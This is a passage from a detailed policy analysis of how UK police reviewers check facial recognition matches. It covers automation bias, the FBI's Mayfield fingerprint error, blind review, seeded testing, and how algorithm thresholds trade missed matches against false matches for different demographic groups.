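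Results from fingerprints may not carry over to faces. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, a training module of five and a half minutes improved novices' fingerprint comparisons, mostly on prints from different people, but did not improve their face comparisons. Part of the fingerprint gain came from a greater tendency to answer "non-match" rather than from greater skill.

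### Practice on known mistakes

Trainees may take a system's fallibility more seriously if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but still tended to check too little.

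The researchers measured how much people checked, and in their simulation a thorough check could expose a wrong diagnosis. But more checking of faces may not lead to a better answer. Police could still copy the method by training reviewers on known false matches from their own software, so that reviewers at least learn how convincing a false match can look.

Practice of this kind also allows feedback, which reviewers seldom get in casework. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on security staff who check identity documents, recommends feedback on both false documents and false identities, along with varied pictures of each person. It also says that most existing courses do not draw on research. But feedback does not guarantee improvement. All eleven courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed included exercises with feedback, and the short ones they tested still failed.

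The choice of training examples may matter as much as the feedback. Training police reviewers mainly on successful matches could teach them to agree with the computer, as the students in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment seem to have learned to do.

Forensic examiners receive feedback over a much longer period, from senior colleagues who review individual comparisons with them. Towler and colleagues think this mentoring may explain more of the examiners' skill than any formal course. They cite an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which weaker performers improved after working with stronger ones. Only a study that followed trainees over time could separate the effect of mentoring from natural talent. Either way, police cannot produce this skill quickly by reissuing guidance.

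### Warning people about a particular group

All of these are requests for the same care with everyone. Warning reviewers which group is most at risk might do more to close the gap, because they cannot learn this from their own cases. None of the face-matching experiments described so far tested such a warning. The closest evidence comes from hiring and lending.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for either a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people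 who had done well on the sums or repaid more.

A third of the professionals decided alone, and another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that the system used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade. Few police reviewers could expect such a specific warning.

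The biased advice still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system, that preference disappeared. With the generic system, professionals favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. They were no less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, but it does not show that warnings are useless. Every group that used the generic system received a warning, which may have weakened the system's influence. The system's influence on any single choice was modest. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time.

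Most participants would have earned more by following either system completely, so they had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice even if they understood the warning. In interviews afterwards, they tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A police reviewer gains nothing from confirming the wrong person, and might respond better to a warning. But the professionals interviewed also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system. A police reviewer would have the same difficulty, because knowing that the software is often wrong about Black women isn't enough to tell which of two similar faces is the wrong one.

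Without a warning, people can follow biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four had equally good CVs, of whom two were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to favour one racial group over the other. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or sales engineer, participants followed the advice closely.

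| Advice from the simulated AI | Advice favouring White candidates | Choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Recommendations severely biased against White candidates made even people who called the advice poor 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than with no advice. It is therefore risky to judge reviewers' independence by asking them how much they trust the software.

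Wilson and colleagues also gave some participants an implicit association test before they chose. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues did not report that the test made people follow the AI's bias less. People may need different training to resist an AI's bias than to recognise their own.

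The four main candidates were equally qualified, so no choice among them was a mistake, and the experiment could measure how far advice moved people's preferences but not their sensitivity. Advice may also have less effect with faces, because two photographs of different people contain some evidence against a match, whereas people choosing between equal candidates have little reason not to follow the computer. But when a picture is blurred and the two people look very similar, a reviewer may have almost as little evidence to use.

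A warning about Black women could be sensible advice even if it changed only the criterion, meaning how much similarity reviewers require before accepting a match. If police search for equally many people who are in the database from each group, a match for a Black woman is more likely to be wrong, so reviewers have reason to require more similarity. But equalising the risk through caution alone would mean raising the criterion for women by about 1.4 standard deviations and leaving it unchanged for men, so that reviewers accepted 0.4% of wrong faces for women and 10% for men. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, replacing the label "same person" with "different people" moved the criterion by only 0.2 to 0.3. If a warning instead worked as well as Skitka's explanation of automation bias, and reviewers applied it only to Black women, 67 Black women would still be wrongly identified for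 every 4 Black men, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

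## Redesigning the review and testing that it works

Reminders and warnings are meant to help reviewers do the same task better. Police could instead change the task, for example by hiding misleading information or adding a second, independent judgement. Fingerprint examiners have more experience with such changes, largely because of a mistake the FBI made in 2004.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent the FBI a digital image of it. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, ran the image through a computer system that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The system returned a list of 20 candidates, and Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth. Green decided that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed.

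*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, dates the FBI's identification of Mayfield to 19 March. The FBI put him under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* traces the error partly to the search itself. Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints had as many as ten ridge details in similar positions. That is extremely unusual, but a search of millions of prints finds the closest lookalikes as well as the right person. One fingerprint expert had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one began with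 a computer search.

Green also let Mayfield's print influence how he read the blurred one. He marked 15 details that the two prints seemed to share, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. Those five were unclear spots that he read as details after seeing Mayfield's print, and none was among the seven he had marked before the search.

The second examiner, John Massey, knew Green's verdict when he checked it. A panel of outside experts thought this knowledge had "tainted" the later checks, but the Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude this. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, and other witnesses described him as careful and independent. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also identified Mayfield, although disagreeing would not have meant contradicting FBI colleagues.

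However, Moses was not a blind reviewer either. He knew the FBI's conclusion, since he later described how the matching details had moved him towards "agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake makes loyalty to colleagues a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out the influence of knowing an earlier verdict. The third FBI reviewer, unit chief Michael Wieners, admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. Even so, a blind reviewer might have made the same mistake, because the prints were alike.

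Spanish police reported in April that the print did not match Mayfield's, but the FBI did not have a new examiner look at it. By then the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone without those connections.

### Judging the probe image before seeing any candidates

Before each search, a police force could have someone check the probe image against a minimum standard for blur, lighting, angle and the number of pixels between the eyes. Police cannot rely on reviewers to notice when a picture is too poor to judge, because people in the experiment by Merino and colleagues stayed confident even when blur reduced their accuracy to chance.

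The FBI has a similar rule for fingerprints. An examiner must decide whether a crime-scene print has enough detail for an identification before looking at anyone's known prints, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). A contractor also developed software for the FBI that scores print quality, based on the assessments of about 86 experienced examiners.

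A minimum standard for image quality would discard some correct matches, because the algorithm in Merino's experiment performed well on all but the most blurred faces. A force could instead run the search and allow the reviewer to answer "cannot tell". The Office of the Inspector General wanted fingerprint examiners to have that option in close cases, because the fear of letting a terrorist go could push them into declaring a match.

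A quality check would not have prevented the error in the Mayfield case. The outside experts agreed that the quality of the digital image had not caused it, although the FBI at first blamed the image. A more direct remedy for Green's mistake is to have examiners mark what they see in the crime-scene print before they compare it with a known one, as the FBI now requires. If they notice something later, they mark it on a second photograph, so that anyone checking the work can see which details they found only after seeing the suspect's print.

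For faces, before seeing the candidates, a reviewer could note the shape of the ear, any scars or moles, and the parts of the probe image too blurred to use. If the reviewer later accepted a candidate because of a mole that was not in the notes, a supervisor would have reason to look again. None of the face-matching experiments described so far tested this procedure, so its effect on the rejection rate is unknown. Writing the notes takes only a few minutes per search, because the reviewer describes the probe image once, however many candidates the software returns.

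### Hiding scores, rank and records

Software could show the returned photographs in random order, without scores, ranks or details from police records. Hiding the computer's verdict would probably help only modestly, because labels changed few answers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. Reviewers would still know that the software had chosen every face on the list.

Hiding police records may matter more than hiding scores, since only the records affected whom people picked in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. The evidence for shuffling the list is even weaker. It made no consistent difference to the errors of the fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study. Shuffling also slows the review, because the right face is usually near the top of a ranked list but could be anywhere in a shuffled list of 200.

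Scores also contain useful information, and people helped by an accurate system made fewer mistakes overall. A force could keep some of that benefit by having reviewers record a decision before they see the score. If a reviewer then changed the decision, the force could compare the two answers to find out whether the score tended to correct mistakes or cause them.

### Choosing reviewers by test

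White and colleagues told Parliament that training improves face identification only slightly compared with selecting people who are good at it. They recommended using validated tests to choose operators and to monitor them afterwards.

Job titles are a poor substitute for testing. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) report that scores on a 20-pair test varied widely among people in the same profession. Among forensic examiners, 53% scored above the estimated 95th percentile for students, as did 46% of super-recognisers and 36% of reviewers trained for quicker comparisons. But each of these groups also included at least one person who scored below the median student.

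Good candidates may be scarce. Towler and colleagues screened 1,600 people to recruit 24 super-recognisers, each of whom scored at least two standard deviations above average on three tests. At that rate, a force that tested 200 officers would find about three. The force could accept a lower standard, but would then gain less.

The choice of test also matters. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, found that researchers define and identify super-recognisers inconsistently. Some common tests measure memory for faces, which a reviewer with both pictures on screen does not need. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes more relevant tests, which used lookalikes chosen with the help of face recognition software. Police super-recognisers did well on these tests.

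Reviewers can score highly overall and still tend to accept strangers as matches, as happened among super-recognisers. A police force that wants to protect innocent people should therefore select reviewers by how many lookalikes they reject while still accepting most correct matches.

### A second reviewer who does not know the verdict

In a blind review, the second reviewer would receive the probe image and the candidates but not the first reviewer's decision, which the investigating officer now knows. Requiring two reviewers achieves much less if the second knows the first one's answer.

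A second reviewer who received only identifications could guess the first examiner's verdict from the request, so the FBI also sends some exclusions and inconclusive results for blind review. A supervisor chooses the blind reviewer from another team and provides unmarked photographs instead of images from the search screen. The examiners interviewed by the Office of the Inspector General said they could not guess the first verdict.

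The best evidence for independent checks comes from an FBI study of fingerprint examiners. About 99.8% of their identifications were correct, and when the researchers compared different examiners' answers on the same prints, they found that a second independent answer would have caught every false identification. However, there were few false identifications to catch, and face reviewers make far more mistakes than these examiners did.

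An expert opinion on a face can also wrongly reinforce an earlier identification. The Conversation's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* reports that Steve Talley's estranged ex-wife identified him as a bank robber in camera footage. An FBI facial examiner backed her claim, but Talley was innocent. He had spent almost two months in maximum-security detention, and later lost his job and became homeless. If the examiner knew about her identification, the second opinion was not independent.

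Blind review takes about twice as much reviewer time. The FBI limits the extra work by requiring blind review mainly where the whole result depends on a single print, as it did in Mayfield's case. Police could likewise reserve it for face matches they intend to act on. They would also lose some correct matches if both reviewers had to accept a match before it went forward. If each reviewer accepted 76% of correct matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 58%.

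### Averaging independent judgements

A force can avoid much of that loss by averaging the reviewers' ratings. Each reviewer rates how similar the two faces are on a scale, without seeing anyone else's answer. If the average is high enough, the match stands. A confident rejection can then outweigh a hesitant acceptance, which is impossible if each person answers only yes or no.

Phillips and colleagues calculated the effect in their 2018 test by drawing people at random from each group and averaging their ratings. They also averaged individual examiners' ratings with an algorithm's scores. The table gives accuracy as the AUC.

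| Judgements averaged | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| One student | 68% |
| Ten students | 88% |
| One trained reviewer | 87% |
| Two trained reviewers | 93% |
| One forensic examiner | 93% |
| Four forensic examiners | 100% |
| Three super-recognisers | 100% |
| Best algorithm alone | 96% |
| One forensic examiner and the best algorithm | 100% |

Ten students together were still less accurate than one examiner, so adding reviewers does not fully make up for a lack of skill. The perfect scores also come from a test in which only eight of the 20 pairs showed different people. Someone who correctly rejected all eight could still have a true error rate of up to 31% on such pairs.

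Averaging a person's ratings with an algorithm's scores can give a less accurate result than the better of the two alone. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) analysed the same test and an older one in which 73 people compared 84 pairs of faces. In the older test, the algorithm alone scored 94.7%. Averaging its scores with each person's ratings raised the mean to 96.2%, but about a quarter of these combinations did worse than the algorithm alone. The gain was largest when the person and the algorithm were about equally accurate.

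The researchers then combined the algorithm only with people who scored within 9.2 percentage points of it, and otherwise used its answer alone. The mean rose to 96.9%, and no combination could lower the mean below the algorithm's own score. They chose the 9.2-point limit from the same answers they used to measure the gain, so the benefit may be smaller with new people. The best limit in the 20-pair test was 18.8 points, which suggests each organisation would need to find its own limit.

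This method is less suited to a police search than to a laboratory test. When a reviewer is weak, the method relies on the algorithm's answer, but in a police search the algorithm has already selected every face on the candidate list. All these faces have high scores, including the lookalikes that the software wrongly returns for Black women, so averaging the reviewer's rating with those scores would carry the software's bias into the final decision. A different algorithm might help more if it did not make the same mistakes on the same groups.

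The human ratings must also be independent. Fysh and Bindemann note that an early experiment got near-perfect results by combining algorithms with people who had not seen the algorithms' answers, whereas operators usually check an answer the machine has already given. NIST adds that forensic casework does not yet combine examiners and algorithms in this way, and that the 2018 experiment did not test the combination in real operations.

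Averaging two people's judgments avoids the problem with the software's score. The table below shows the effect on the 990 wrong returns for Black women and 40 for Black men in the worked example, again with reviewers whose sensitivity is 2.

| Arrangement | Right faces accepted | Black women wrongly accepted | Black men wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 76% | 99 | 4 |
| Two blind reviewers who must both accept, with independent errors | 58% | 10 | 0.4 |
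| Average of two blind reviewers, with independent errors | 76% | 17 | 0.7 |
| Average of two blind reviewers, with half the variation in their errors shared | 76% | 55 | 2 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the third, because a close lookalike or a blurred picture can mislead both people. Even then, averaging would prevent almost half of the errors without losing more correct matches. The ratio between the groups would again stay about the same.

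### Testing the review with known answers

A force can find out whether any of these changes work by adding searches with known answers to its reviewers' ordinary workload. This method, called a seeded test, resembles the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software, except that a reviewer also judges the results.

Testers would photograph volunteers and make the pictures as blurred or badly lit as real probe images. They would leave one photograph of the volunteer in the reference database for some searches, and remove all of them for others so that every face returned was wrong. The reviewers would know that the force ran such tests, but not which searches were tests. Someone who knew the answers would have to intercept each accepted match before it reached an investigator, because a person in the database could otherwise become a suspect.

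For each group, the force would record how often reviewers reject wrong faces and how often they accept right ones. It needs both figures to tell skill from caution. It should also count each search once, as a mistake if the reviewer accepts any wrong face. Otherwise 15 lists of 20 strangers would count as 300 separate tests, although most of the faces might be easy to reject.

The false candidates must be ones that the force's own software returned at its usual threshold. This could make the test laborious for some groups. At the laboratory's rates, testers would need about 3,000 searches to produce 300 false returns for Black women and about 75,000 to produce as many for Black men. They would need fewer searches with a larger database, which produces more false returns. Lowering the threshold for the men would also produce more, but these would probably be easier to reject, making the comparison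 between the groups unfair.

The FBI considered a similar test after the Mayfield case. Its review team proposed adding decoy prints to the packages sent for blind review, with difficult non-matches in up to 10% of them. The Office of the Inspector General recommended using decoys in a small share of all second reviews, without involving the original examiner in choosing them. Wieners and several examiners tried to make suitable prints but found this difficult and time-consuming. The FBI settled for sending blind reviewers real exclusions and inconclusive results. These make the first verdict harder to guess, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows the right answers for certain.

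Dror and Wertheim hid test prints in the casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, so the method is practical at least on a small scale. No police force appears to have published such a test of its face recognition reviewers. In *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*, Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald report on a workshop that the Metropolitan Police co-hosted in October 2023. Participants mentioned some discussions about how to measure the combined effects of bias, and said it would be important to understand how confident operators feel about overruling the system.

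### How many searches the test needs

A force can say with 95% confidence that its reviewers wrongly accept someone in fewer than 1% of seeded searches if they make no such mistakes in 299 independent searches. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no mistakes in *n* searches would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299.

The number required rises with one mistake or a stricter target, such as the 0.4% that would equalise the risk in the worked example.

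| Mistakes seen | Searches needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 748 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 1,185 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 1,572 |

Before the test begins, the force must choose how many searches to include and how many mistakes to allow. If it kept adding searches until the result looked good, the 95% confidence would no longer hold. It should also plan for more than the minimum of 299 searches, because reviewers with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 without a mistake.

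These numbers assume that each answer is independent of the others. But a careless reviewer tends to make several mistakes and a skilled one very few, so we learn less about reviewers in general from 300 answers by ten people than from 300 answers by 300 people. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's answers are. If ρ is 0.1, an illustrative value, ten reviewers with 30 searches each provide only as much information as 77 independent answers. Giving them more searches would add little, because ten reviewers could never provide the equivalent of more than 100. To get the equivalent of 300, the force would need about 39 reviewers with 30 searches each.

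If those ten people review every match in the force, 299 searches divided among them like their normal work would be enough to judge their average error rate, but not each person's. A reviewer who makes no mistakes in 30 searches could still have an error rate of 9.5%. Testing everyone on the same few lookalikes causes a similar problem, because the result would depend heavily on how difficult those faces were.

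A force would need at least 1,794 seeded searches with wrong faces, plus others with right ones, to show an error rate below 1% for women and men separately in each of the Asian, Black and White groups. That is about 7% of one month's searches across the Police National Database but nearly half a year's work for Police Scotland, so smaller forces would do better to run the test together. Comparing groups can take even more searches. Testers would need nearly 700 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%.

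White and colleagues argue that police should budget for regular tests of this kind, which measure how the software and its users perform together on images like those in the force's own casework. They add that a face recognition system costs far more than the price of buying and installing the software.

### Signs of a failing check

Between seeded tests, a force can check its ordinary records for warning signs, such as near-total agreement with the first verdict. Wieners told the Office of the Inspector General that he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean the first examiners were very careful, or that the second check caught little. By 2011, after the reforms, all the examiners interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements.

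Near-total agreement with the system is less informative in live face recognition, where nearly all alerts are now correct, because a skilled officer and one who accepted everything would have almost identical records. But nearly every face on a long candidate list is wrong, so a complete log should contain many rejections. If it contains none, either the reviewers accept too many matches or the force keeps only the matches they pass on, in which case nobody can check their work.

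Very quick acceptances are another reason for concern, because even forensic examiners lose their advantage when rushed. If most reviewers accept matches within seconds, they are probably not comparing the faces feature by feature. Speed alone does not prove carelessness, though. Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers did well even in two seconds, and reviewers can safely reject an obviously different face at a glance.

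Differences in rejection rates between groups are harder to interpret. In a seeded test, if reviewers rejected a smaller share of the wrong matches of Black women than of Black men, the review would be adding to the software's bias. Ordinary records show only the share of all returned faces that reviewers reject, and that share should differ between groups if the software makes more mistakes on one of them. Suppose the software returns one face per search in 100 searches for women and 100 for men, and 50 of the faces returned for women and 10 of those for men are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject 50 for women and 10 for men. A reviewer who rejected 10 from each group might appear even-handed, but would have accepted at least 40 wrong matches for women.

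## Correcting the threshold or the algorithm

Police can also remove errors before a reviewer sees them. Raising the threshold affects every search at once and requires no reviewer training. Replacing the algorithm takes longer, but a better one can return fewer wrong people without missing more of the right ones.

### What a higher threshold would do

The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's software at five thresholds. The table's second column covers searches for people who were in the database, and the other columns cover searches for people who were not.

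| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned, all groups | Wrong person returned, Black women | Wrong person returned, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

If police raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 and ran 10,000 searches of each kind, the software would return a wrong person 250 fewer times and miss the right person 160 more times. Raising it again to 0.90 would prevent only 20 more false returns and cause another 550 misses.

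For Black women, moving the threshold to 0.85 would cut the number of wrong faces returned from 990 to 120 (88%), while the share of right faces returned would fall only from 99.4% to 98.0%. To reject 88% of wrong faces by being cautious, the illustrative reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 would also have to reject about one in five correct matches.

Reviewers would still check the remaining matches. If they accepted 10% of wrong faces at either threshold, they would wrongly identify 12 Black women at the stricter threshold instead of 99. They would probably do somewhat worse with the closer lookalikes that pass a stricter threshold. But even if the share they accepted rose from 8.5% to 21%, as it did among the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues, the number of Black women wrongly identified would fall from 84 to 25.

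However, a higher threshold does not make the risk equal. The false positive rate for Black women is 2.7 times the rate for Black men at 0.70, 6 times at 0.75 and 25 times at 0.80, although the difference between the two rates shrinks from 45 percentage points to 9.5. The laboratory noted the same pattern across its groups, with a higher threshold reducing everyone's risk but leaving a larger share of the remaining errors with some groups. A police force that judged fairness by the ratio alone would choose 0.70, even though nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women who are not in the database return somebody else at that threshold.

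### Why the price is higher in casework

The loss of correct matches at 0.85 is small only if the pictures are good. When a still is blurred or dark, the software tends to give the right person's custody photograph a lower score, so the threshold may exclude that person even if a sharp portrait would easily pass. The laboratory warned that scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit their pictures. It measured the loss only on clear photographs of volunteers, so police can't use its figures to estimate how many burglars they would miss.

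A higher threshold could lose fewer correct matches if investigators chose the best frame from the footage. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

The Police National Database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database. To keep false positives as rare as in the test, police would need a higher threshold, which would make them miss more of the right people.

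The Home Office's *Summary* of the test reports that the software returned over 99% of true matches at the police setting. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach 99%, which suggests that police use a setting in that range. But the test searches used clear pictures of volunteers, and the software may find far fewer of the people in shop camera footage.

### The reversal of 2024

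Police had already tried a higher threshold. Liberty Investigates reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, when a review by the National Physical Laboratory found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, then ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

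The council's documents say that the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit. Their objection was serious because each lost lead could mean an unsolved crime.

Pete Fussey, who had studied the Metropolitan Police's live trials, objected to the forces' position, asking whether face recognition is useful only to people who accept its racial and gender biases. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and added that wrong matches waste police time and harm the people identified. The wasted time matters because the forces were counting all leads, including wrong ones.

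The fall from 56% to 14% does not show who was right. Of 10,000 searches, 5,600 would have returned someone before the change and 1,400 after it. Suppose the software had been finding everyone police were looking for who was in the database. If there were 1,500 such people, the higher threshold could have removed 4,100 false results and only 100 correct ones. If there were 5,000, it must have removed at least 3,600 correct results and no more than 600 false ones. Police could have narrowed this down by checking how many of their confirmed identifications would have passed the new threshold.

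The Home Office and the council refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold police now use. Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, explained in the written answer *Police* that a chief constable sets it for all forces on the council's behalf, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. According to the inspectors' figures cited by CaraComp, 74% of searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026, a higher share than before the 2024 change. Police may have lowered the threshold further, but better pictures, a larger database or a different way of counting could also explain the increase.

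When the Home Office relied on reviewers in December 2025, then, police had already tried a measure that reduced the bias and withdrawn it.

### Replacing the algorithm

The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm made by the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and photographs as the Cognitec test, and an almost identical database. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. The right person's photograph always scored at least 3,981, and no wrong person's scored more than 3,051. At any threshold between those two scores, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and never returned a wrong person, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

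Outside that range, differences reappeared. When the threshold was low enough that 5% of searches returned a wrong person, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though the differences between the six groups of women and men could have been due to chance. When the threshold was high enough that the software missed 5% of the right people, the software found 98.3% of Asian men but 90.2% of Black women, and the variation between groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

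The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports only the narrower claim that some settings produce no errors for any group when the pictures are good. In casework, poor pictures would lower the scores of correct matches, and a larger database would raise the highest score a wrong face reaches, so the range of error-free settings could shrink or disappear.

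The test was also too small to detect rare errors. Software that returned a wrong person in one in 10,000 searches would probably have made no such mistake in the laboratory's 3,914 searches. With the same threshold and a database a hundred times as large, it could return a wrong person in about one in 100 searches.

Even so, the Idemia algorithm is probably a real improvement. When the laboratory lowered the algorithm's threshold until 2% of searches returned a wrong person, the rates ranged from 0.8% for Black men to 3.8% for Black women. Cognitec had a similar overall rate at a threshold of 0.80, but its rates ranged from zero for White men to 9.9% for Black women.

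An algorithm can become more accurate without becoming fairer. Liberty Investigates reports that the database's algorithm was updated in 2021, and that in Home Office tests the next year it returned seven times as many correct matches. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Cognitec has released newer versions since then. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes a Cognitec marketing manager as saying that the upgrades have greatly reduced bias. The claim comes from the vendor, but police could have had it tested while they waited for Idemia's software.

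The replacement was not in general use by late 2026. In March 2026 Jones still expected operational testing in "the coming months", and in November the Home Office announced that forces could start rolling out the algorithm "from next year". That same month, according to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. By then, reviewers had worked for more than two years with software that police chiefs knew to be biased.

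The new algorithm would not rule out another reversal either. The Home Office's *Summary* of the Idemia test leaves later changes to the settings to the police as a matter of operational policy. If forces again complained of too few leads, the police could lower the threshold to a level where error rates differ between groups.

### The Essex tests

Essex Police has used live face recognition since August 2024 and has commissioned two tests of its software. In the first, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. It was more likely to identify men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. The difference for Black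 participants was statistically significant.

The force paused its use of the system and asked the supplier to improve the software. Three months later, the force received a second set of results, from the National Physical Laboratory, which had used footage from an earlier evaluation for other forces. The laboratory also found that the system identified Black men most often and White men least often, but this difference was not statistically significant.

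The results of the two tests conflict less than they seem to. Detection rates were highest among Black people in both, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The tests also used different footage, which could have made the difference clearer in one than in the other.

False alerts were very rare in the Cambridge test, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of participants. If ethnicity made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance of at least four of the six being Black. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is hard to reconcile with the assurance in Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

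The force resumed with a threshold of 55 on the software's own scale, one of the settings at which the laboratory had found no statistically significant bias. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had advised against a higher threshold because the system would miss more offenders. He also thought lowering it to 51 might not be worthwhile, since that would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to false alarms. If those are percentage points, and 20 people in a crowd of 10,000 are on the watchlist, police using the lower threshold would find one more wanted person in every three such crowds and get about 23 more false alerts in each.

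The supplier told Essex Police that it had made improvements to reduce the disparity and was working on more. The force cites no new test of the changed software, so the evidence for a threshold of 55 apparently comes from the earlier version.

Officers could not have corrected the unequal detection, however carefully they checked the alerts. Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted White people walk past, and the system correctly alerts officers to 60 of the Black people and 45 of the White people. An officer who makes no mistakes confirms all 105 alerts, but no officer compares the faces of the other 40 Black people and 55 White people with the watchlist. The officer could make the numbers equal only by letting 15 wanted Black people go.

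No one in this example is wrongly accused, but wanted people are more likely to escape if they are White. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that this difference warranted further investigation. The force also studied its earlier deployments and found no disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. It could not have found the problem in those records, because they leave out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert.

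Wilding and Booth report that experts thought changing the settings could fix the disparity, which may have arisen because the developers trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces. By contrast, the Cognitec software missed Black men most often at a threshold of 0.90. A force therefore needs to test its own software to know which group it misses most often.

### Separate thresholds for each group

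A single threshold gives each group a different error rate, so police could set separate thresholds for different groups. The laboratory did not propose this, but its results for Cognitec's software allow a rough calculation. The table raises the threshold to 0.85 for the three groups with the highest false positive rates at 0.80, and keeps 0.80 for the others.

| Group | Threshold | Wrong person returned | Right person returned | Right person returned if everyone has 0.85 |
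|---|---|---|---|---|
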